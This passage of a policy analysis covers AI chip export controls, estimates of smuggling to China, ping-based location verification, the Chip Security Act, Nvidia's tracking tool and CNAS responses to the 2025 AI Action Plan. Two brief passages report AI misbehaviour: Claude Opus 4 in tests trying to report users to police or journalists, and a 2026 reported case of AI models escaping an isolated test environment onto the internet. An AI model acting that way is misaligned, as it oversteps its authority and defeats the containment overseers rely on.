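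They acknowledge most of this, calling the result an extrapolation from known cases and saying that their approach probably understates how hard smuggling is because they looked for ways it could succeed. The main text is less careful in places. They write there that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips reached China, but in the simulation this is only more likely than not. Advocates of tighter controls later quoted the median without the range, which makes the estimate sound like a count.

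In October 2023, the same authors had given a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their new median was about eleven times that. New reporting justified some increase, but a jump this large shows how much such estimates depend on what journalists happen to find.

The case for better enforcement holds even if the median estimate is wrong. A few confirmed orders worth over $100 million each show that a $55 million budget was too small. The estimate matters more for judging whether the controls still work. They were working well if smuggled chips made up 1 percent of China's new training compute, but not if the share was 40 percent.

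### What Grunewald and Fist recommended

They made six recommendations, most of which BIS or the companies could carry out without a new law:

- Chip companies and their distributors should check buyers much more thoroughly, require the same of the firms they sell to, and report to BIS on what they do.
- BIS should require owners to report transfers of more than 100 controlled chips over three months if a foreign party or place is involved.
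- Chip designers should add location verification, which lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China.
- American intelligence agencies should map smuggling networks and share leads with BIS.
- Congress should reward whistleblowers with a share of the penalties, and let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf.
- Congress should raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to the $313 million that the White House had requested.

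The reporting requirement would help a great deal in a case like the Malaysian one. A shell company that bought 2,400 chips would have to report if it later moved them, and if it lied, BIS would at least have the serial numbers and the name of the last declared owner. Shell companies are easy to abandon, though, so the threat of a fine would deter them less than it would deter the distributors that supplied them.

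Grunewald and Fist say the extra money would pay for itself if BIS collected penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, less than 2 percent of their median estimate for 2024. But if smugglers moved only 10,000 chips, BIS would have to catch about a fifth of them.

### How location verification works

An inspector who visits a data center once can't tell whether the chips will still be there a month later. Location verification would let the chip's owner repeat the check as often as necessary, without anyone visiting. The method that Grunewald and Fist consider most promising uses the time a message takes to reach a chip and come back:

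1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a query containing a new random number.
2. The chip signs that number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops the owner from preparing the answer in advance.
3. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km between the server and the chip.

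Suppose the server is in Singapore, about 2,000 km from the nearest part of China. A chip just across the strait in Malaysia responds in 3 milliseconds, so it must be within 300 km of the server and cannot be in China. If the owner ships the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, a response takes at least 26 milliseconds. Relaying the query through a computer in Malaysia doesn't help, because the message still has to travel to Shenzhen and back.

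A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because the delay sets only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A reply after 25 milliseconds could come from a chip in southern China or from one in Malaysia on a congested connection. The check can therefore rule out that a chip is in China, but it can't prove that the chip is there. Checking chips near the Chinese border also requires a server close to them. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a server in the city within about 1.5 milliseconds.

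According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart, but precise enough to show that a chip in Malaysia has not gone to China.

The method has bigger gaps than its accuracy:

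- It doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia that passes every check.
- It doesn't stop a smuggled chip from working. Once in China, the chip simply fails to answer, and BIS learns that it is missing but not where it went.
- It depends on the secret key staying in the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another computer near the server.

Knowing which chips are missing is still useful. If 2,000 chips from a single Malaysian buyer stop responding in the same month, investigators know which buyer to look at and which distributor supplied it. Grunewald and Fist wanted chip designers to keep a list of chips and their buyers, and to investigate and tell BIS whenever a notable batch went missing. Over time that would make shell companies harder to use, though a new one could probably still get away with smuggling its first order.

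The proposal builds on CNAS papers from 2024 about security features in AI hardware. One of them, *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposed on-chip mechanisms that could help enforce export rules after a sale. Location verification is one of the more modest ideas of this kind, because it reports where a chip is without controlling what the chip does.

### The Chip Security Act

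Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate in May 2025. As Grunewald and Fist describe it, the bill would have required location verification on restricted AI chips within six months. Exporters would then have had to tell BIS whenever a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern.

Their paper mentions the bill in one sentence and doesn't endorse it. They recommended a less sweeping approach, in which chip designers would build the location verification feature and BIS would encourage this by making regular proof of location a condition of export licenses for owners outside the United States. BIS already had the power to do this, and it could have started with a few risky destinations and changed the terms if the method worked badly. The bill would have put the requirement into law for all covered exports.

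With the Diffusion Rule gone, most sales to Malaysia and Singapore, where the paper's main cases took place, needed no licence. So for those sales BIS could not attach the condition to a licence unless it wrote a new rule. That is a good argument for some kind of mandate, even for people who would have preferred to start with licences.

Later drafts of the bill were looser. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That text gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Location checks by ping and periodic on-site audits would each qualify, and Commerce would choose the mechanism.

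Rehman objects that the text calls for periodic inspections but not random ones, so owners could move chips around before the auditors arrive. The Malaysian smugglers did something similar when they rented a data center to fool Nvidia's inspectors. Grunewald and Fist had recommended location verification largely because manual checks are easy to cheat, yet Commerce could satisfy the 2026 text with manual checks alone. The text also limits the requirement to techniques feasible on the day of enactment, which protects companies from demands they can't meet but gives them less reason to develop better ones.

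### Nvidia's objections and its change of course

Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way in. Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier over alleged backdoors in the H20, so it was also trying to reassure its customers.

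This is a strong argument against a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It applies much less to a ping, because a published feature that signs a random number is very different from a secret backdoor. Grunewald and Fist stress that their method gives the chip designer no access to the owner's data, and that the owner decides when to run the check. The security risk isn't zero, since any new firmware can contain bugs, and the owner would have little choice if refusing meant losing its next shipment.

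Foreign buyers may not care about the difference. A government that already worries about American surveillance could see any reporting feature that Washington requires as a first step toward more control, and no technical description will fully remove that concern. Few such buyers could go elsewhere in 2025 or 2026, because Chinese factories made too few good chips even for China. The objection will matter more if Huawei ever has plenty of chips to export.

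Chip companies also doubted that the requirements were workable. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

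Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Voltgrid News reported that the tool covered more than 100,000 chips by then. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) notes that the tool is free, which weakens the objection about cost, at least for buyers. Nvidia pays for the software and servers, but automated checks could replace some of the inspections it already carries out.

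The tool falls well short of what Grunewald and Fist proposed. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refuse. It also did not say whether BIS would see the data outside an audit, whereas the May 2025 bill would have required a report whenever a chip stopped responding. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, but most of the smuggling cases in the 2025 paper involved H100s, which are older. 100,000 chips is also fewer than the paper's median estimate of the number smuggled in a single year.

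Nvidia made the announcement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee. By then the bill had a good chance of passing. In July 2026 lawmakers had moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

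Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, first signaled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the plan had needed only Scott's approval, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed. At the hearing that day, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, said that every exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

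The version heading into the defence bill may not require location tracking. Faisal says it would direct Commerce to require either that or inventory monitoring, so officials could choose only to count chips. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 4 December, and leaders expected to release its text within days.

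## The AI Action Plan: what CNAS authors asked for and how they judged it

Chips were only part of what CNAS researchers wanted from the new administration. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, they laid out a broader program in CNAS's *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025). By "promote" they meant building and using American AI faster, and by "protect" they meant keeping its most sensitive parts away from China. They had four main requests:

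- Faster permits for data centers and the power plants that supply them, so that American companies would have less reason to build in the Gulf.
- Stronger security for data centers, because a rival that steals a finished model's weights avoids the cost of training it.
- Money and a legal mandate for the AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department body that the Biden administration had created in November 2023 to test advanced models.
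- Explicit legal authority to keep the most dangerous models from adversaries if technical safeguards fell short. They wanted this to be a priority for the first 100 days.

The most far-reaching request was for legal authority over open models. The Diffusion Rule had exempted these models, whose weights anyone can download, including users in China. Keeping the weights from China would require the power to block their publication. The CNAS researchers limited the proposal to models likely to pose serious national security risks and stressed the value of open-source software, but they didn't say how dangerous a model would have to be or who would decide.

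### The March submission

Three days after his inauguration, Trump ordered his staff to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) collected ideas through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which drew more than 10,000 responses. Eight CNAS researchers replied on 17 March. Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025), in *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, made 17 recommendations under five themes:

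- Promoting American AI. They wanted secure data centers built faster, talented people recruited from around the world, a strategy for selling American AI abroad, and a President's Council on AI modeled on an earlier council on bioethics. They also proposed a system for quickly removing censorship from Chinese open models.
- Protecting it, through better chip controls, tighter security at AI companies and data centers, and continued study of open-weight models.
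- Monitoring and shaping the most advanced AI. This meant more expertise inside government, research on reliability, and regular talks with China on AI security.
- Securing the American lead in AI and biology. They asked for stricter screening by companies that make DNA to order and by cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.
- Getting the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

By March, the January request for legal authority had become much softer. The researchers asked only that the government keep assessing open-weight models and make sure it could protect highly sensitive capabilities if they appeared. The summary of their recommendations mentions neither a new law nor a deadline.

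### What the July plan took up

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends a long list of actions to federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure and foreign policy. It has no budget, and agencies need Congress to grant many of the powers and most of the money to carry it out. The plan gives a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

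| CNAS request | When | What the July plan does | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centers and power | January, March | Exempts more projects from environmental review and opens federal land | Yes |
| Government testing of advanced models | January, March | Puts CAISI in charge, working with developers | Yes |
| A strategy for promoting American AI abroad | March | Sets up export packages of chips, models and applications | Yes |
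| Security for AI companies and data centers | January, March | Offers companies help, and sets standards for high-security data centers | Mostly |
| Removing censorship from Chinese open models | March | Has CAISI test Chinese models for censorship | Partly |
| Screening by DNA makers and cloud laboratories | March | Makes federally funded institutions use DNA makers that screen; funds cloud laboratories without mentioning screening | Partly |
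| Location verification for chips | June | Tells agencies to "explore" it | Partly |
| Recruiting foreign talent | March | Nothing | No |
| A President's Council on AI | March | Nothing | No |
| Regular talks with China on AI security | March | Nothing | No |
| Legal authority to keep dangerous models from adversaries | January | Nothing | No |

Where the plan only partly matches a request, it sometimes leaves out the harder half. A test can show that a Chinese model repeats Communist Party talking points, but people who download the model still get the censored version. Michael Depp, one of the March authors, welcomed the tests and also asked the government to help companies, nonprofits and hobbyists release copies with the censorship removed.

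The DNA rule goes further than a voluntary pledge because the plan calls for enforcement. But the rule applies only to institutions that receive federal research money, so a private buyer could still order from a company that doesn't screen. Cloud laboratories could become another gap, since the plan would fund more of them.

The plan overlaps heavily with CNAS's requests, but that is weak evidence that CNAS influenced it. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* also found many of the company's proposals in the plan. The Institute for Progress (IFP) had asked for faster data-center construction, government testing of models and better export controls. Joe O'Brien of IAPS connected his institute's earlier work to the plan's new center for sharing information about AI security threats.

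Most of the requests the plan adopted also suited an administration that already wanted more data centers and fewer permits. The plan left out recruiting foreign researchers, which conflicted with Trump's immigration policy, and a power to block the release of models, which conflicted with his dislike of AI regulation. If outside advice made a difference, it was most likely on CAISI, because it had been unclear whether the Biden-era institute would survive, but CNAS was one of several groups asking for the same thing.

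### The comments of 23 July

Nine CNAS researchers annotated the plan on the day of its release, in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). They liked most of it. Their strongest doubts were about the administration's other policies, especially on trade, which they thought could undo what the plan was meant to achieve.

Chilukuri saw a tension between publicly seeking "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. He wrote that foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies and feared that Washington would use AI as leverage the way it used trade. He preferred partnerships that protect other countries' sovereignty. He had used the word himself in March, when he and his colleagues called securing "America's AI dominance" crucial. His July objection is still a good one, because allies were far more likely to read the president's plan than a think tank's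 submission.

He did praise the export packages. Huawei had often won mobile network contracts by offering equipment, financing and support together, and he thought it was past time for the United States to do the same. Egan also liked the packages. She argued that American companies were concentrating on ever more powerful models, while many countries wanted practical applications that China might supply first. She added that a complete package would give countries less reason to build their own AI.

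That last advantage is close to what worried Chilukuri. A government that buys its chips, models and applications from one American group depends more on the United States than one that buys only chips. The packages will probably appeal most to countries that can't afford an alternative, and least to the richer allies whose worries he described.

Kilcrease and Gertz, the trade specialists, were the most skeptical. Kilcrease warned that tariffs could raise new barriers to building data centers just as the plan removed old ones. She also found it curious that the section on American chip manufacturing never mentions tariffs, although the Commerce Department was investigating whether to impose them on chips. Gertz wrote that trade policy had led allies to question whether the United States was a trusted partner, which would make an AI alliance harder to build. The reversal on H20 sales had left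 allies unsure of Washington's chip strategy.

An earlier Cato Institute comment responding to OSTP's request also argued that new tariffs worked against American leadership in AI.

Kilcrease disagreed more directly with the plan's approach to allies who don't copy American export controls. The plan threatens them with tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. She replied that allies already knew about these threats, and that such controls are the hardest to enforce and the easiest to evade. She would rather offer allies benefits, such as faster licensing, in return for tighter controls.

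Ruby Scanlon had a similar concern about chipmaking equipment. The United States and its allies restricted sales of major chipmaking machines to China but not of many of the components inside them, and the plan calls for new controls on those components. Scanlon called this a logical next step but wanted Commerce to first study which components matter to projects such as China's $43 billion effort to build its own extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest chip patterns. She warned that if other countries kept selling similar parts, China would still get them and American companies would lose revenue that pays for research.

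Withers questioned whether officials could carry out the plan's rule that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". He thought "top-down" was an important qualification because a model can pick up a slant from its training data without anyone intending it. But an official who sees only the model's answers can't easily tell whether a developer put the slant there. He also pointed out that some useful tasks require knowledge of disputed subjects. A model that advises on future weather trends, for example, has to know some climate science.

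He supported the plan's position on open models. He wrote that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in both capability and use, and that fixing this should be the priority. He noted that a 2024 government report had left room for restricting open models later, and thought the plan arguably did too. This is much weaker than the power CNAS had requested in January, because leaving room for a restriction doesn't give anyone the authority to impose it.

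Egan welcomed the focus on energy, citing Anthropic's estimate that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, the capacity of about 24 Hoover Dams. But she thought the administration was nearing the limit of what it could do without Congress, because opponents can still delay large power projects in court. She suggested building some capacity with close allies. She also approved of helping companies protect their models, and added that the government might eventually have to make protection mandatory.

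Congress had just removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The plan instead directs agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. Chilukuri expected the effect to depend on how broadly the administration read "AI-related", and suspected that the sums would grow as the government used more AI. The January paper also aimed to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but through a federal system of oversight, whereas the plan discourages state rules without putting much in their place.

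None of the nine researchers complained that the plan left out requests for foreign talent, a President's Council, talks with China or new legal authority. This is partly because they were commenting on particular passages. But Kilcrease pointed out that tariffs were missing, and her colleagues could have done the same for their own proposals.

### The case for emergency planning

Morgan Peirce, who also commented in July, called the plan's actions on AI-related cyber incidents "welcome but insufficient" and wanted officials and companies to rehearse for them together. Four months later, CNAS published a full report on the subject, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by Egan, Michaels and Withers. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate money, funded it.

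They accepted the administration's view that private companies should lead and that heavy regulation would hold them back. But companies, which know their models best, have the least reason to reveal the models' flaws. When Anthropic disclosed that in tests its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists, critics attacked the company, although later tests found similar behavior in other companies' models. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on weapons-related tests. A voluntary system can therefore hurt the companies that cooperate most.

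Their other main argument is that AI advances faster than the government can write rules for it. A federal rule typically takes two to three years to go from proposal to final form. In the 180 days between Trump's order and the finished plan, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. If a developer openly releases a model that can automate catastrophic cyberattacks, nobody can take it back.

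Egan and colleagues also argue that preparation protects innovation, because one bad accident could turn the public against AI. Their example is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The accident killed nobody, but after it and the Chernobyl disaster the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. This is a poor example for a report on incident response, because the reactor's containment worked as designed and the public lost confidence anyway. A well-handled AI accident might not prevent a backlash either. Aviation, which they also discuss, is a better example, since decades of safety regulation helped people trust flying. They admit the comparison is imperfect because AI has many more uses than an aircraft and its dangers are more speculative.

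They made nine recommendations, grouped around three abilities that the government needs: to see dangers coming, to change policy quickly and to respond when something goes wrong. The most specific were:

- Make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and give it $59.2 million a year.
- Protect employees of AI companies who report dangers, and draw up a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation fails.
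- Create a working group under OSTP and the National Security Council to prepare for particular emergencies and report regularly to Congress.
- Hold regular exercises with AI companies, and set up an AI Security Review Board that could investigate incidents and demand evidence.
- Discuss incident response with other countries, including China.

Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024 and kept spending at the same level in 2025, while Britain's equivalent was due to get $88 million for 2026. The proposed budget would pay for 100 employees at $342,000 each, including benefits and overheads, plus $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel and $5 million for compute. Even with full funding, the assumed salary of $190,000 would be lower than that for a job on OpenAI's evaluation team, which paid between $200,000 and $370,000 plus shares.

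The staffing plan is also a little odd, because it assigns ten people to watch for Communist Party influence in models, as many as it assigns to biology or to cyberattacks. The report's case rests mostly on biological and cyber threats, though including Party influence may have helped sell the budget to the administration.

The plan for compulsory testing is a weaker version of the January request. Egan and colleagues now asked only that officials work out in advance which powers they had and which they lacked, instead of asking for a new power straight away. This was more realistic in late 2025, and it would save time in a crisis. But they also say some dangers can't be reversed once a model is public. If existing law didn't cover such a model, officials would still have to wait for Congress, even with a good contingency plan.

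The case for a review board has since become easier to make. In July 2026, according to a later CNAS commentary by Scanlon and Egan, OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known incident of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and getting onto the internet without permission. Outsiders will want an independent account of such an event, which a company investigating itself can't provide.

### Which actions the government carried out

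The administration moved fastest on the parts of the plan it could carry out by executive order. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed orders on data-center permits, exports of American AI packages and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. According to Egan and colleagues, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, were easier to manipulate with certain attacks and promoted Communist Party narratives.

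That fall, OSTP carried out another action from the plan by asking the public which regulations were holding AI back. In *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*, Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (2025) called this "precisely the wrong question" at a time of growing public concern about unregulated AI.

Actions that relied on Congress went more slowly. As of 1 November 2025, CAISI's funding had not increased, and the Senate had proposed giving it $6 million for the next year, about a tenth of what Egan and colleagues wanted. A law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats had lapsed on 30 September, although the plan's new information-sharing center would depend on that protection. The main powers of the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used to make AI developers report to the government, lapsed the same day.

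In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to deny some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws it judged onerous. This was the broad reading of "AI-related" that Chilukuri had suspected, since broadband grants have little to do with AI research. A few weeks earlier, Egan and colleagues had warned that blocking state laws without a strong federal system to replace them would leave gaps in national security.
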